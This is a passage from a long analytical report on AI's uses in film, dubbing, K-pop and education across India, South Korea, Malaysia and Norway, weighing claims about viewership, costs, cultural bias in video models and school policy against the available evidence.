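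Some well-known directors are more favourable. Shakun Batra has used AI to make a five-part series, but told AFP he doesn't want the technology to replace human expression. Shekhar Kapur, who made "Elizabeth", thinks AI will open film-making to people who could never afford film school and will destroy only film-makers whose work is predictable. He also said AI couldn't yet give a great performance because stars act with their eyes. Both men have a stake in the technology. Batra runs a company that uses it, and Kapur is due to direct a science-fiction series made entirely with AI tools.

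Many of the enthusiasts The Hollywood Reporter India interviewed run AI businesses, and the best-known objectors are established directors who can find work without AI. Neither group gives much idea of what an ordinary assistant director or editor in Mumbai thinks.

### Writers and voice artists

India's Screenwriters Association comes closer to representing ordinary workers. It told The Hollywood Reporter India that many writers already use AI language models at some stage of their work, though most don't use them to generate scripts. But it also objects to how companies built these models, and has pressed its demand for consent and payment in a government consultation on AI and copyright.

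The association also says that AI has reduced the research, transcription and translation work that used to give new writers an income. This complicates Chuang's warning about young people who avoid AI. These young Indian writers lost paid work because other people adopted AI, whether or not they used it themselves. Those jobs may also have been how they got to know the business.

Voice artists have more to lose, because the tools that make dubbing more convincing can also replace them. About 20,000 freelancers dub films and programmes into India's languages. Ghazal Khanna, who has dubbed Netflix titles, estimates that AI has already replaced 70% to 80% of the brand voices in major Indian television and video commercials. She says the work paid only about 3,000 rupees a day on average. A company that uses AI for an advertisement can also do without the studio, the coordinator who finds the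 voices, the dubbing director and often the sound engineer.

Khanna's percentage is one working artist's estimate for advertisements, which may need only a line or two of speech. Film dubbing may change more slowly because it requires acting. But Amarinder Singh Sodhi, general secretary of the Association of Voice Artists, has said of his members, "If AI takes over, we are finished."

Artists in other countries have made similar demands. In a December 2025 ballot held by Equity, the British actors' union, 99% of those voting said they would refuse to let productions scan them digitally until they had better protection from AI, on a turnout of 75%. The ballot was indicative, so it didn't legally protect actors who refused, but it is far better evidence of artists' opinions than a panelist's impression. In October 2025, a Japanese trade body whose members include Studio Ghibli asked OpenAI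 to stop training its video model Sora 2 on their work without permission. Those members are mostly companies protecting their property, and some may use AI themselves.

The British actors wanted control over copies of themselves. Like SAG-AFTRA in 2023, they weren't rejecting all AI. Chinese actors may want the same control, but without collective bargaining they have no comparable way to show it, so the absence of a Chinese ballot doesn't mean they accept what is happening.

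### How JioStar sold "Mahabharat"

The Mahabharata, an epic about a war between two branches of a royal family, is sacred to many Hindus. JioStar (2025) announced its version as India's "first-ever AI-powered premium entertainment series", with 100 episodes in the first instalment. The series began on the streaming service JioHotstar on 25 October 2025 and on the television channel Star Plus the next evening. Kevin Vaz, JioStar's head of entertainment, said it combined a timeless epic with "machine intelligence" and mirrored "the spirit of a new India".

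JioStar made AI the main selling point of its series, which is an odd choice if viewers don't care how a series is made.

Subramaniam put more emphasis on the people involved, telling The Hollywood Reporter India that 130 or 140 people had worked on the series, including writers, directors, composers and sketch artists. He said the process resembled making an animated film, and he was annoyed that people thought his team had simply typed requests into ChatGPT. He said much of the work went into keeping characters consistent and making their speech and emotions convincing.

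### Views, viewers and ratings

JioHotstar said in a press note that the series had more than 6.5 million video views on its first day, according to Indian Broadcasting World's *JioHotstar's AI-powered 'Mahabharat' breaks records with 6.5 mn views* (2025). C21Media reported that reaching this figure took "days", but the reports published at the time give one day. AnimationXpress' *JioHotstar's AI-powered 'Mahabharat'* adds that this was the service's biggest opening for a long-running show, which is a narrower record than its biggest opening of any kind.

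It also describes the 6.5 million as 2.1 times the service's average "reach". Reach normally means the number of different people who saw something, whereas one person can account for several views. The reports don't explain how JioHotstar got from one measure to the other, or how long someone has to watch before it counts a view. The 6.5 million may therefore include views from people who disliked the episode and stopped after a minute.

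*AI meets mythology* (Moniz, 2025) reports that the total had passed 26.5 million by 10 November. In April 2026, the Reuters investigation in The Business Standard still gave it as "at least 26.5 million", again from the company. Either hardly anyone watched after the first two weeks or, more likely, JioStar gave Reuters an old figure. However, a company with a much better number would normally share it.

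JioHotstar has more than 300 million users, so even if each of the series' 26.5 million views came from a different person, fewer than one user in eleven had tried it by early November. Reuters compares the 26.5 million views with the 200 million people who watched an earlier television version between 1988 and 1990. That comparison is harsh, because Indian viewers had far fewer programmes to choose from then, and it is also inexact, because one person can account for several views.

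An independent estimate would be more useful than the company's own count. Ormax Media's *Top 50 Streaming Originals in India* uses weekly surveys to estimate how many people watched at least half an hour of each programme in 2025, counting each person once. "Mahabharat" isn't on the list, where the lowest entry had 8.3 million viewers. The sixth season of "The Legend of Hanuman", an animated series on the same service that also draws on Hindu mythology, came 11th with 16.2 million. That series began in 2021, well before AI could have generated it, and has had years to build an audience.

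The list doesn't quite support the conclusion that Indians will watch animated mythology but not when AI makes it. Ormax doesn't say whether it tracked "Mahabharat". The series also ran on ordinary television and came out only about two months before the year ended. Netflix released its own animated series about the same war two weeks before JioStar's, and that isn't on the list either. The list does show that 26.5 million views shouldn't be mistaken for 26.5 million viewers, because "Mahabharat" would have ranked fourth in the country if that many people had watched for half an hour.

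The series scored 1.4 out of 10 on IMDb, where the public rates films and programmes, when Reuters checked. People choose whether to rate a series, and the angriest are often the most eager to do so. Some may have given it the lowest score to protest against AI without watching an episode. The score therefore doesn't measure what the average viewer thought, and neither does the view count. It does show that many of those who voted were very hostile to JioStar's flagship experiment.

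### Whether Indian viewers "don't care"

Bugaj didn't blame AI for the series' disappointing reception. "Indian consumers kind of don't care," he told TheWrap. He thinks they judge a programme by its quality, however the studio made it.

Many of the complaints are consistent with this. The Business Standard reported that IMDb users criticised the series for bad lip-syncing, poor-quality sequences and unnatural styling. Viewers can object to these flaws without having any opinion about AI, just as they complain about bad effects in conventional films.

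However, AI caused some of these faults, so viewers may have been reacting to it whether or not they cared about its use in principle. Pal (2025), a critic for the Hindustan Times, noticed that the river goddess Ganga couldn't seem to blink, that the lips didn't match the Hindi dialogue and that the characters' teeth were distracting. She thought the god Brahma looked like George Clooney in a Santa Claus beard. These are common weaknesses of AI video that better tools may fix. But Pal also wrote that watching the first episode felt like "artistic betrayal" and that AI's domination of creative fields gave her the creeps, and better visuals wouldn't answer those objections.

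Some viewers had rejected the idea before seeing an episode. One of the top comments on the official YouTube trailer, with more than 2,600 likes, said that people didn't want films made entirely with AI, "Especially Mahabharat". C21Media found that many critics objected to using AI to tell sacred stories. This is awkward for studios such as Galleri5, because AI saves them the most in this genre, where a careless image is also most likely to offend.

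Part of the reaction may be about religion rather than AI. "Adipurush" and "Kalki 2898 AD", two earlier films based on Hindu epics, also upset viewers with their unusual treatment of the stories, as 123telugu pointed out in an article about the backlash to "Mahabharat". On the morning after the premiere, 123telugu's *OTT* (2025) had reported that viewers were impressed and even praised the Hindi lip-syncing. Eight days later the site described reactions as mixed. Both articles summarised social media, where it is easy to find a few posts to support almost any conclusion.

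The Malayalam-language film "Rekhachithram" (2025) supports Bugaj's claim better than his employer's series does. It includes a younger version of the actor Mammootty, who was in his seventies. The film-makers created it by giving an AI system more than a thousand old photographs of him. They also altered archive footage of John Paul, a screenwriter who died in 2022, so that he appeared to speak new lines. The Hollywood Reporter India found no noticeable backlash and reported that curiosity about the "AI Mammootty" helped the film, which earned about $6.7 million worldwide on a modest budget.

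Like "Raanjhanaa", "Rekhachithram" used AI to make a famous actor do something he hadn't done on camera. But "Rekhachithram" was a new, mostly conventional film whose story called for a younger Mammootty, while the AI version of "Raanjhanaa" changed an old film that people already loved. Indian audiences therefore seem quite willing to accept AI-assisted films. It is much less certain that they would watch AI-generated films, the kind Bugaj had been hired to make.

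A researcher could test the claim that nobody cares by showing the same scene to two random groups of viewers, telling only one group that AI had made it, and asking both how much they liked it. If the scores were the same, Bugaj would be right about that kind of scene. The trailer comment suggests that at least some informed viewers would rate the scene lower, but it doesn't show how many.

Even that experiment wouldn't show whether Indians differ from Americans. That would take a survey that asked large samples in both countries, and preferably in China and South Korea too, the same question about AI in films. Cheng doesn't report any panelist citing such a survey. General surveys of attitudes to AI are a poor substitute, because someone may be happy to use AI to translate a menu but object to a film that uses it to depict a god.

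Despite the reception, JioStar was exploring original stories made with AI, Alok Jain, a senior executive, told Reuters. He described the response as "a mix of appreciation and healthy debate". Bugaj said that now JioStar had been first, it was time to make things that were "excellent". A large company can afford to learn from an unpopular series, so JioStar's decision to continue reflects its own plans more than what viewers want.

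### The AI K-pop star

Rao said that South Korean fans were invested in the creation of the K-pop company's AI star rather than put off by it. The company recruits its most devoted fans, and the AI holds personal conversations with each of them. Cheng doesn't name the company or the star.

Several Korean companies have produced something similar. The Asia Business Daily's *Su So Jin Debuts, Humanoid Demonstration* lists virtual artists from two of the largest K-pop companies, SM Entertainment and HYBE (through a subsidiary). SM's artist, naevis, began as a character in the fictional world of the girl group aespa. A smaller firm, Pulse9, launched the AI group Eternity in 2021. Neither naevis nor Eternity is a good match for a star still in development in May 2026, and Rao may have meant a project that the company hadn't yet announced.

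Fans haven't always welcomed these artists. When SM was preparing to launch naevis in 2024, Hype Malaysia's *Aespa's AI Lore Character NAEVIS' Upcoming Debut Sparks Mixed Reactions From Fans* (2024) found opinion divided. Another group, Eternity, turned scepticism into success, according to KOCCA's *AI Meets K-POP*. KOCCA is the South Korean government's agency for promoting the country's entertainment, so it has a reason to present the group favourably, but even it acknowledges the early doubts.

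Virtual K-pop's most impressive figure comes from Plave, a boy band of animated characters that drew about 37,000 people to two concerts at a dome in Seoul. Real performers provide the characters' voices and movements, so Plave isn't really an AI act. Its fans have accepted animated faces, but that doesn't mean they would accept a singer with no person behind it, which was the question in naevis's case.

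Korean music companies have largely decided to use AI. Kim (2026), in *AI is no longer optional in K-pop*, writes that AI has become part of everyday life in the business "whether the industry welcomes it or not". Fans have more choice, because they can ignore an AI star, and those who volunteer to help build one presumably like the idea already. Rao didn't claim otherwise, and described the company's approach as "not about broad reach".

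## Whether cheap production and locally trained models open new markets

A production for a narrow audience has to be cheap, and the panel expected AI to make it so. Bugaj told Cheng that nobody could make a $100 million film for furries (fans of animal characters with human traits) who love "Star Trek", but someone could make something smaller for them. He thought there were thousands of similarly devoted audiences who would pay.

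Even with cheap production, his example would require an independent film-maker to get permission from Paramount, which owns "Star Trek", before selling the film. Audiences who share a language, a region or a piece of history are better prospects, because no studio owns what interests them.

### How many viewers a film needs

Suppose a film earns $5 from each paying viewer after cinemas or streaming services take their share. The table shows how many viewers it would need to break even. The numbers are hypothetical.

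| Production cost | Viewers needed without marketing | Viewers needed with marketing at $3 per viewer |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 20 million | 50 million |
| $20 million | 4 million | 10 million |
| $500,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 |

The $20 million film costs a fifth as much as the most expensive one, which matches the saving Galleri5 claims for mythology and fantasy. It still needs millions of viewers, so a saving of that size helps studios that already make films for mass audiences more than it helps a small fandom. An audience of 100,000 is large enough to justify a film that costs $500,000.

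AI lowers the cost of finding those viewers much less than it lowers the cost of production. If marketing costs $3 for each viewer who brings in $5, only $2 is left for production. If it costs more than $5, each new viewer adds to the loss, and the film can't break even however cheap it was to make. Marketing costs also explain the losses at the phone-drama app ReelShort.

Bugaj's fandoms may be cheaper to reach than most audiences, since their members already gather online and recommend things to each other. But if AI lets one person make a film for them, many others can too, and the fans will have no more time to watch than before.

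### How Barve made "Mann-Pishach"

The Indian director Rahi Anil Barve has good reason to want to work without a studio. His horror film "Tumbbad" took nine years to reach audiences, and in Variety India's *Indian studios want ‘new’ but not ‘too new’, ‘ambitious’ but not ‘risky’* he calls spending that long on one film "foolish". He made "Mann-Pishach", an 80-minute folk-horror film, for under 33,000 rupees (less than $400). According to CineJosh's *Mann Pishach* (2026), it follows a lonely junior officer investigating a stone dome in a remote village.

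Barve filmed two actors on his iPhone, then used AI to generate their costumes and everything around them. He told The Hollywood Reporter India that images generated from scratch often look unreal, and that the result is more believable when the AI copies something that exists. Galleri5 applies the same principle with its motion-capture suits, but Barve needed only a phone and, as India TV (2026) reports, a home PC.

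Barve also had to deal with AI's weakness at facial expressions and dialogue. Viewers of "Mahabharat" complained about the lip-syncing. The characters in "Mann-Pishach" don't speak, and a narrator tells the story instead. This suits folk horror quite well, but it would ruin most comedies. Barve thinks film-makers who are serious about AI will have to develop "an entirely new storytelling language".

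The budget can't include normal wages. Ghazal Khanna said voice artists earn an average of 3,000 rupees a day, so 33,000 rupees would pay one for 11 days. Barve presumably didn't charge for his own time, which a company would have to pay for. Dipankar Mukherjee says Studio Blo typically needs six to twelve months to make an AI feature, compared with two or three years for a conventional animated one. Even a small team's salaries over six months would cost far more than $400.

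CineJosh announced that the film would go straight to YouTube on 18 March 2026. Barve therefore managed without a studio or a distributor, though a beginner's first film on YouTube wouldn't have attracted the same press coverage. The release also isn't evidence that a niche audience will pay for such a film.

### The film from Malaysia

Bugaj's other example was a feature about LGBTQ+ issues and domestic violence by a man in Malaysia, which he had seen the previous year. Bugaj said the subject could have got the director arrested if local censors had reviewed the film. The director generated it with AI and released it at festivals abroad. Cheng's article doesn't give the film's title.

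The most likely candidate is "Parut", by Mohd Hisham Saleh. Its entry on the festival submission site FilmFreeway, *PARUT*, lists a length of 88 minutes, a budget of 30,000 ringgit (about $7,000) and a completion date of October 2025. The length and date fit, but the subject doesn't fit very well. The synopsis describes a burn survivor, her stepfather (a traffic policeman) and the temple riot that scarred her. It doesn't mention a same-sex relationship or domestic violence.

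Hisham's earlier AI film "Jiwa Korup", about a corrupt officer, does include a same-sex relationship, a theme he calls sensitive in Malaysia in WILDsound's *JIWA KORUP film, reactions LGBTQ+ Festival (interview)*. But that film is only 15 minutes long. Bugaj may have combined the two in his memory, or he may have seen something else. He can't have meant "Pirate Queen: Zheng Yi Sao", a historical epic that Malaysian cinemas showed, according to cj.my's *Malaysian filmmakers redefine cinema with fully AI generated feature*.

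Even if "Parut" is the wrong film, it supports part of Bugaj's argument. Hisham couldn't raise the money to make it conventionally, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Local AI film ‘Parut’ garners international acclaim* (2026), and it later won prizes at small festivals in New York and Bali. Like Barve, he found a form in which AI's faults are acceptable. He had said that consistent movement and convincing emotion were among the hardest things to get from AI on "Jiwa Korup". In "Parut", he says, faces may change and dialogue may seem fragmented because people remember trauma that way.

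But "Parut" hasn't opened a market. Hisham describes it as non-commercial and hopes Malaysians will see it at limited screenings. AI can save a director the cost of a crew, but cinemas still can't show a film that censors reject.

"Dreams of Violets", a 75-minute docudrama about civilian resistance in Iran, is a better example of a film that conventional methods could hardly have produced. The brothers Ash and Pooya Koosha made it in three months for $2,000, and the Tribeca festival in New York scheduled its premiere for June 2026, according to The Independent's *The AI-generated movie set to raise eyebrows at major film festival* (2026). The brothers live in exile and can't film in Iran, so a bigger budget wouldn't have got them the locations.

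### Who would keep the money

The Hollywood Reporter India gives the sceptics' reply to stories like these. They say people have repeatedly promised that the internet would empower individual creators, but each time a few platforms ended up with most of the power while large numbers of people produced cheap work for them. They add that the businesses in between, which had supported many middle-class careers, shrank.

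It is economically reasonable to expect this again, because when almost anyone can make a film, films become plentiful and viewers' attention becomes scarce. The platforms control much of that attention through their recommendations and sell access to it as advertising. A film-maker who saves money on production may therefore have to spend it on promotion. This is already happening to some extent in China, where ByteDance owns both a leading video model and the apps.

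India's government is more optimistic. The Press Information Bureau's *Frames of the Future* (2026) argues that AI lets independent film-makers compete at a higher level and that AI dubbing can bring regional stories to new audiences. Dubbing could help a niche film, because 100,000 interested people may be easier to find across ten languages than in one. But it also removes some of the protection that language gives regional film industries. Kannada films, for example, will face more competition in Bengaluru from foreign films dubbed into Kannada.

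Large companies have a legal advantage too. The lawyer Priyanka Khimani told The Hollywood Reporter India about a project whose creators finished it before realising that it might infringe copyright. Nobody had checked whether the underlying material was licensed. A conglomerate can pay someone to check, but a director working alone on a home PC probably can't afford to, and a cautious distributor may turn the film down.

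Even if the sceptics are right, independent film-makers may not be worse off than before. The sceptics' argument is mostly about who gets the larger share, and someone who previously couldn't make a film at all might be content with a small share. The prospects look worse for people who already earn a living from medium-sized productions.

### Why AI models get other cultures wrong

The panel also hoped that countries would build models that depict them properly. A video model learns which images tend to go with which words. If most of the weddings in its training data feature a white dress and a church, it will tend to produce those when someone types "wedding". The user can ask for a Tamil wedding, but if the training data includes very few of them, the model may fill the gaps with details from the weddings that are most common in the data.

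Sometimes the data contains plenty of pictures of a place, but they are unrepresentative, and adding more of the same kind would make the bias worse. Malik Afegbua, a Nigerian artist known for AI-generated pictures of elderly Africans as fashion models, says that the prompt "A boy in Lagos" usually produces a poor child in a dirty city. In Zikoko's *How Malik Afegbua Is Combatting Bias Against Africa in AI* (2025), he adds that asking for a handsome boy in beautiful Lagos doesn't fix this, and that the prompt "Nollywood", the name of Nigeria's film industry, produces a picture of a village.

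Researchers have found similar faults in newer video models. *CultureVidBench* (2026) tested seven and found that they favoured better-represented cultures and struggled with particular practices and rituals. *CultureScore* (2026) used 2,943 prompts covering ten countries and asked people from those countries to judge the results. LTX-2 scored highest for visual quality but lowest for cultural faithfulness, so a producer who chooses a model for its visual quality could end up with footage that misrepresents the culture it shows.

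*CultureScore* also separates who appears in a video, what they do and where they are. More detailed prompts improved the settings most. Behaviour was the hardest to correct and the most closely related to what local viewers preferred. For a film-maker, describing exactly how a grandmother greets a guest is much harder than describing the courtyard where she does it. Filming an actor who already knows the greeting, as Barve's method allows, may work better than writing a longer prompt.

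Stories that mix cultures, such as films about migrants, are even harder for models. *When Cultures Move* (2026) combined people, actions and places from China, the United States and Romania, and found that models did substantially worse with these mixtures than when everything came from one culture.

Developers can add local knowledge to an existing model by training it further on local clips with accurate descriptions. This strengthens the connection between, say, the name of a festival and what people do there. The descriptions matter as much as the clips, because a model can't learn the name of a dance from a video labelled "people dancing".

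### India's video model

India has other AI models besides the one Rao mentioned, which was trained on local imagery. The government is supporting several through the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of roughly $1.2 billion, but most of the well-known ones don't make pictures. BharatGen handles text and speech and reads documents, according to India's Department of Science and Technology. The Chariot-1 models, released in November 2026, are multilingual and generate speech in 11 Indian languages, according to India Blooms' *Move over global AI giants?* (2026).

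Varya, a video model from the Bengaluru company Avataar AI, is the project that best matches Rao's description. The Indian government launched it on 12 June 2026, about two weeks after the panel. *Video Story Generating Indigenous AI Model Varya launched* (2026), from India's public broadcaster News On AIR, quotes the ministry describing Varya as built to depict the country's regions, festivals, clothing and everyday life.

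Avataar built Varya from Wan 2.2, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using distillation, in which a faster model learns to imitate a slower one. Video models typically begin with random noise and clean it up in steps, and Varya takes four steps compared with Wan's 50. Avataar also trained Varya on a curated collection of Indian material, according to The Next Web's *India’s Avataar AI launches a video model that costs $0.005 per second*. The panel had worried about Chinese models' bias towards Chinese imagery, and Varya may retain some of that bias because it is based on Wan.

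Speed makes Varya very cheap. At half a cent per second, generating 90 minutes of video once would cost $27. Twenty attempts at every shot would cost $540, compared with $10,800 at the ten cents per second that better-known models typically charge. The saving could matter a great deal to someone with Barve's budget, but it is small beside the cost of a $500,000 film. Avataar's founder, Sravanth Aluru, said in The Pioneer's *India won’t be second to anybody in developing AI models* (2026) that he expected to create markets among people who had found video too expensive and cumbersome to make.

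The ministry says Varya's faster method keeps "comparable output quality", but The Next Web judges that leading Chinese models are far ahead of it in realistic movement and sound. That is a serious weakness for drama, where a model's mistakes about a culture also show in how people move. The claim that Varya depicts India accurately comes mainly from the company and the ministry that supported it.

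The Free Press Journal's *India launches Varya AI video model* reports that a public demonstration was available at the launch, and that Avataar planned to let others download and modify the model and its training data. No released film or series appears to have used Varya. India's best-known AI production, "Mahabharat", can't have depended on it because it came out eight months before the model.

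### Afegbua's African archive

Afegbua told Cheng that he wanted to build an African language model from local data, imagery and stories. He has started gathering data through Legacy Link, his project to record the memories of Nigerians aged 80 and over. He is using these memories to train language models meant to answer questions as those people might have. In Ikorodu, near Lagos, he worked with a state development body and UNESCO to teach traditional chiefs about AI, and made 3D scans of artefacts, according to TechCabal's *How Malik Afegbua is using AI to rescue Nigeria’s fading oral histories*.

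Much of the rest is still a plan. Afegbua wants to pay royalties to people whose data a model uses and to keep the data in Africa instead of selling it to a large technology company. He had paid for the work himself as of 2025, and his core team has three to five people. He told Zikoko that he was working on a generative AI system, but there's no sign that he has released a video model or that a finished production has used one. A language model trained on interviews would help a screenwriter more than an animator, since it could supply a story about old Lagos but not images of it.

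One chief in Ikorodu told Afegbua that cultural stories weren't meant to be shared. Afegbua persuaded people there to take part, but the chief's objection would apply to an African company's model as much as to an American one, so local ownership doesn't settle who may share a community's stories.

### Norway's National Library

Norwegian law requires the National Library to collect and preserve what people publish in the country, as NTNU's *Large Language Models for Norwegian Contexts* explains. Schussler told Cheng he was "working with the government" to train his company's models on this collection, which goes back hundreds of years. He thought this would help protect Norwegian culture as everything became more alike.

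The library's extensive AI work has been on language. It led the government project Mímir, which Sigma2's *Mímir* (2025) describes as a test of how copyrighted material affects the performance of Norwegian language models. The results persuaded the library that such material was valuable enough to pay for. In August 2026 it launched new models in the Borealis series, which cover written Norwegian, Sami and the transcription of speech, according to Sigma2's *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it*. The announcement mentions no image or video model.

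Having a copy of a work doesn't give the library the right to train AI on it. In December 2025 it signed a deal with Kopinor, which represents Norwegian rights holders. Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026) sets an annual payment of 45 million kroner, roughly $4.5 million, for the use of newspaper text. According to the library's *Årsrapport 2025* (2026), the articles must be at least a year old. Publishers can withdraw their work from future training. The library may share the finished models, but users mustn't use them to try to recreate the original articles or to replace the newspapers' services.

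These terms give rights holders much more than the WGA won in 2026, but they are of little use to a film company. The agreement excludes photographs, illustrations, sound and moving images, and it doesn't allow the library to pass the newspaper text to anyone else for training. A company such as Reimagine would have to make its own agreement with the rights holders, and the library would then help deliver the material.

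There is no public record that Reimagine has made such an agreement or received any of the collection, and no released production appears to have used a model trained on it. Schussler's remark may refer to ongoing talks. He might get access sooner to books and pictures whose copyright has expired, since nobody would have to license them. But a model trained on those would depict nineteenth-century farm clothes more accurately than a flat in modern Oslo.

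## What schools in South Korea, Norway and the United States teach about AI

Many children already use AI for homework. When the panel warned about the next generation, it assumed that other countries are preparing these children better than the United States is. Its evidence was a textbook in South Korea, the quality of Norway's education system and a petition in California.

"Preparing" could mean several things. A teacher can use AI to teach another subject, for example with maths software that gives easier problems to a struggling pupil. A teacher can explain how AI works and why it makes things up, without the class having to use it. Or a teacher can show students how to make a film with AI, which is mostly a job for film schools. A child could use adaptive maths software for years without learning anything about how a video model works or how to direct a scene with one.

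### South Korea's AI textbooks

AI textbooks were the flagship education policy of Yoon Suk Yeol, South Korea's conservative president until 2025. His government promised that they would adapt lessons to each pupil, help prevent dropouts and reduce teachers' workload, according to Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West. It approved about a dozen publishers to develop them, spent more than 1.2 trillion won (about $850 million) on the programme and planned to make the textbooks compulsory.

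The publishers had to work quickly. Kang Kyung-sook, a member of parliament who opposed the programme, told the education minister in January 2025 that a printed textbook takes 18 months to develop, nine to review and six to prepare. The AI textbooks got 12, three and three months. Their review was two-thirds shorter even though the software was new to everyone.

In November 2024 a teachers' union and several civic groups sued the minister for abuse of authority. They objected to making the textbooks compulsory and said the government had overlooked risks to children and their data. In January the government made the first year a voluntary trial. By then parliament had impeached Yoon for trying to impose martial law.

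The textbooks reached classrooms in March 2025. *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (Choi, 2025) lists the subjects as English and maths for the third and fourth grades of primary school, with computer science added in middle and high schools. Ko Ho-dam, a high-school student on the island of Jeju, told Rest of World that technical problems had delayed all his classes. He found it hard to concentrate while working alone on a laptop, and said the lessons weren't tailored to his level, although that was their purpose.

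Other students, teachers and parents complained about factual errors, privacy, screen time and extra work. Some teachers disagreed. Kim Cha-myung, a primary school teacher near Seoul, said the textbooks saved him time and helped weaker pupils, and that children enjoyed the game-like exercises. One publisher argued that the textbooks could also help children who weren't confident in Korean. The companies said they had followed the country's security rules and stored no personal data.

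On 4 August 2025 the National Assembly passed a law limiting the legal definition of a textbook to printed books and e-books. Schools could still use the AI versions as supplementary material but lost the funding that had paid for subscriptions. The share of schools using them fell from 37% in the first semester to 19% in the second, according to figures that Kang compiled.

Other counts for the first semester are lower. Choi puts adoption at around 30%. *South Korea slows down AI education*, published by the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, cites government data from March 2025 showing adoption of about 24% to 29%, depending on the subject and type of school. Some schools may have joined after March, and a count of schools that used any of the textbooks would be higher than a count for one subject.

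The fall to 19% isn't a reliable measure of what teachers thought of the software, because schools had lost their funding and the new president, Lee Jae Myung, had promised during his campaign to end the policy. But even the 37%, from a semester when schools chose freely, was well short of the nationwide adoption that Yoon's government had planned.

The programme mostly used AI to teach other subjects. Pupils were most likely to learn about AI itself in computer science, and the first textbooks didn't cover music or art. Even if everything had gone to plan, the textbooks would have done little to help a future animator directly.

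### What Rao may have meant

Cheng paraphrases Mrinalini Rao, the Google researcher on the panel, as saying that South Korea's government "is putting together an AI textbook for students". Rao spoke in May 2026, nine months after the country's AI textbooks lost their legal status. If she meant that programme, her example was out of date and counted against her point, because South Korea had tried AI textbooks and largely abandoned them.

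She may instead have meant a new book that teaches children about AI. Someone who leads Google's research in international markets would probably have heard that an $850 million programme had collapsed, which makes this reading more plausible. But Cheng gives the remark only one sentence, which isn't enough to tell which she meant.

In November 2025, South Korea's education ministry published a plan to teach AI to the whole population, including adults. Dong (董, 2026), in *韩国实施全民人工智能教育战略*, an article in China Education Daily, describes three parts of the plan: people should understand the basic principles of AI and data, learn about ethics and privacy, and be able to solve practical problems with AI tools. Vocational high schools are to concentrate on AI, software and robotics, while universities offer general courses on AI.

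Dong's account is more favourable than the Korean reports. It describes the digital textbooks as spreading from three subjects to many, which is hard to reconcile with their loss of status and the fall in use. It also says computing has become compulsory in primary and secondary schools. In June 2026, Kwon (권, 2026) reported in *초등생 절반이 챗GPT 쓰는데…AI 교육은 여전히 '실과 한 단원'* that primary schools still had no separate computing subject, and that their regular AI teaching consisted of parts of a practical-skills course in the fifth and sixth grades. Dong and Kwon could both be right if that course is compulsory, but a few units are much less than Dong's description suggests.

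Kwon explains that the lessons also follow a curriculum from 2022, when chatbots had barely appeared, so they don't cover AI's tendency to invent facts or the possibility that relying on it weakens thinking. Yet 51.2% of primary pupils in a 2025 survey by the Korea Press Foundation said they had used AI. Kim Su-hwan, a professor and vice-president of the Korean association for computer education, said that primary schools gave the subject far too little time and that no coherent programme connected them to middle and high schools.

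Chuang blamed American educators for much the same failure. A Korean panelist could have made the same complaint about educators in South Korea.

Korean companies are worried about falling behind too. Park (박, 2026) reports in *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접* that several textbook publishers have dismissed developers since the programme collapsed. Visang Education cut its research spending by 37% in the first nine months of 2026 and i-Scream Media by 66%, although both companies' sales and operating profits had risen. Park also reports fears that Korean firms won't be able to compete as China and Singapore press ahead with AI in education. These fears concern companies that sell educational software, so they are little evidence of what children know.

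Under its newest plan, the government will help pay for university students' subscriptions to AI services from March 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to provide free access to paid versions of generative AI services* (2026). It has set aside about 20 billion won ($15.1 million) for the first year. Universities will pay part of the cost, and 167 of them have expressed interest. Small private universities outside the Seoul area will get larger subsidies. The ministry wants to stop poorer students from being at a disadvantage now that skill with AI matters for study and employment.

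The plan is closer to what the panel had in mind than the textbooks were. A film student could use a subscription to draft a treatment or, if the service includes images and video, to test a scene. But the plan pays for access, not teaching.

### Norway's near-ban for young children

Schussler credited Norway's education system with people's nuanced view of AI. About three weeks later, on 19 June 2026, the Norwegian government announced what Reuters described as a near-ban on generative AI for the youngest pupils (Solsvik 2026, *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school*).

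The rules are recommendations, which the government asked its education directorate to issue. Digi.no's *Klar beskjed fra regjeringen* sets them out by grade:

- In grades 1 to 7, roughly ages 6 to 13, schools should generally not give pupils access to AI. Children who need AI-based tools for particular reasons can keep them.
- In grades 8 to 10, schools can introduce AI gradually and carefully, once teachers have learned enough about it themselves.
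- In upper secondary school, students should learn to use AI appropriately, so that they are ready for further education and work.

The education minister, Kari Nessa Nordtun, said pupils must learn about AI even while they aren't using it. She thinks the youngest lack the knowledge and self-control to use it well, and she doesn't want schools to repeat the mistake of uncritically giving small children digital devices. Sørbø and Elster (2026), in *Støre vil ha KI ut av barneskolen*, quote her as saying that children should learn to read, write and do arithmetic first.

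The announcement was one of several measures to limit screens in schools. Norway banned smartphones from schools in 2024. In *Læreplanendring om varsom bruk av digitale enheter på 1.-4. trinn* (2026), the education directorate, Utdanningsdirektoratet, told schools that from August digital devices must not dominate teaching in the first four grades. The government also proposed a legal guarantee of printed teaching materials. In August Nordtun asked schools to ban AI glasses, partly so that children needn't wonder whether someone is filming them, according to Digi.no's *Kunnskapsministeren ber skoler forby KI-briller* (2026).

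The policy can fairly be called "nuanced" because it treats a 7-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. The directorate, Utdanningsdirektoratet, had recommended something similar in *Alderstilpasset bruk av KI* (2024), which said that pupils needed to learn to handle AI tools but that schools should shield the youngest. Denmark followed a similar course in November 2026. Its new guidelines recommend that children start learning about AI in grades 4 to 6 and use it for schoolwork from grade 7 at the earliest (Jyllands-Posten, *Minister*, 2026).

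But this nuance doesn't support the panel's contrast between an open-minded world and a fearful America. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said that uncritical use of generative AI makes children more likely to skip important steps in learning, and an American student could have signed a petition for the same reason.

The policy also met little opposition for being too cautious. Parliament had voted unanimously in May for clear, age-adapted guidelines. The proposal before it also sought more exams with limited access to aids (Stortinget, 2026). One teachers' union had complained in January that the authorities had waited far too long to act. Another, Utdanningsforbundet, welcomed national guidelines but thought removing access to AI for every primary pupil seemed very intrusive.

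### What happens in Norwegian classrooms

Practice in Norway is looser than policy. *Kunstig intelligens i skolen* (Marti, Rønning and Johansen, 2026), a report for the education directorate, found that 73% of primary and lower secondary schools and 93% of upper secondary schools used AI tools in autumn 2025. Only 25% and 52%, respectively, had a plan for using them.

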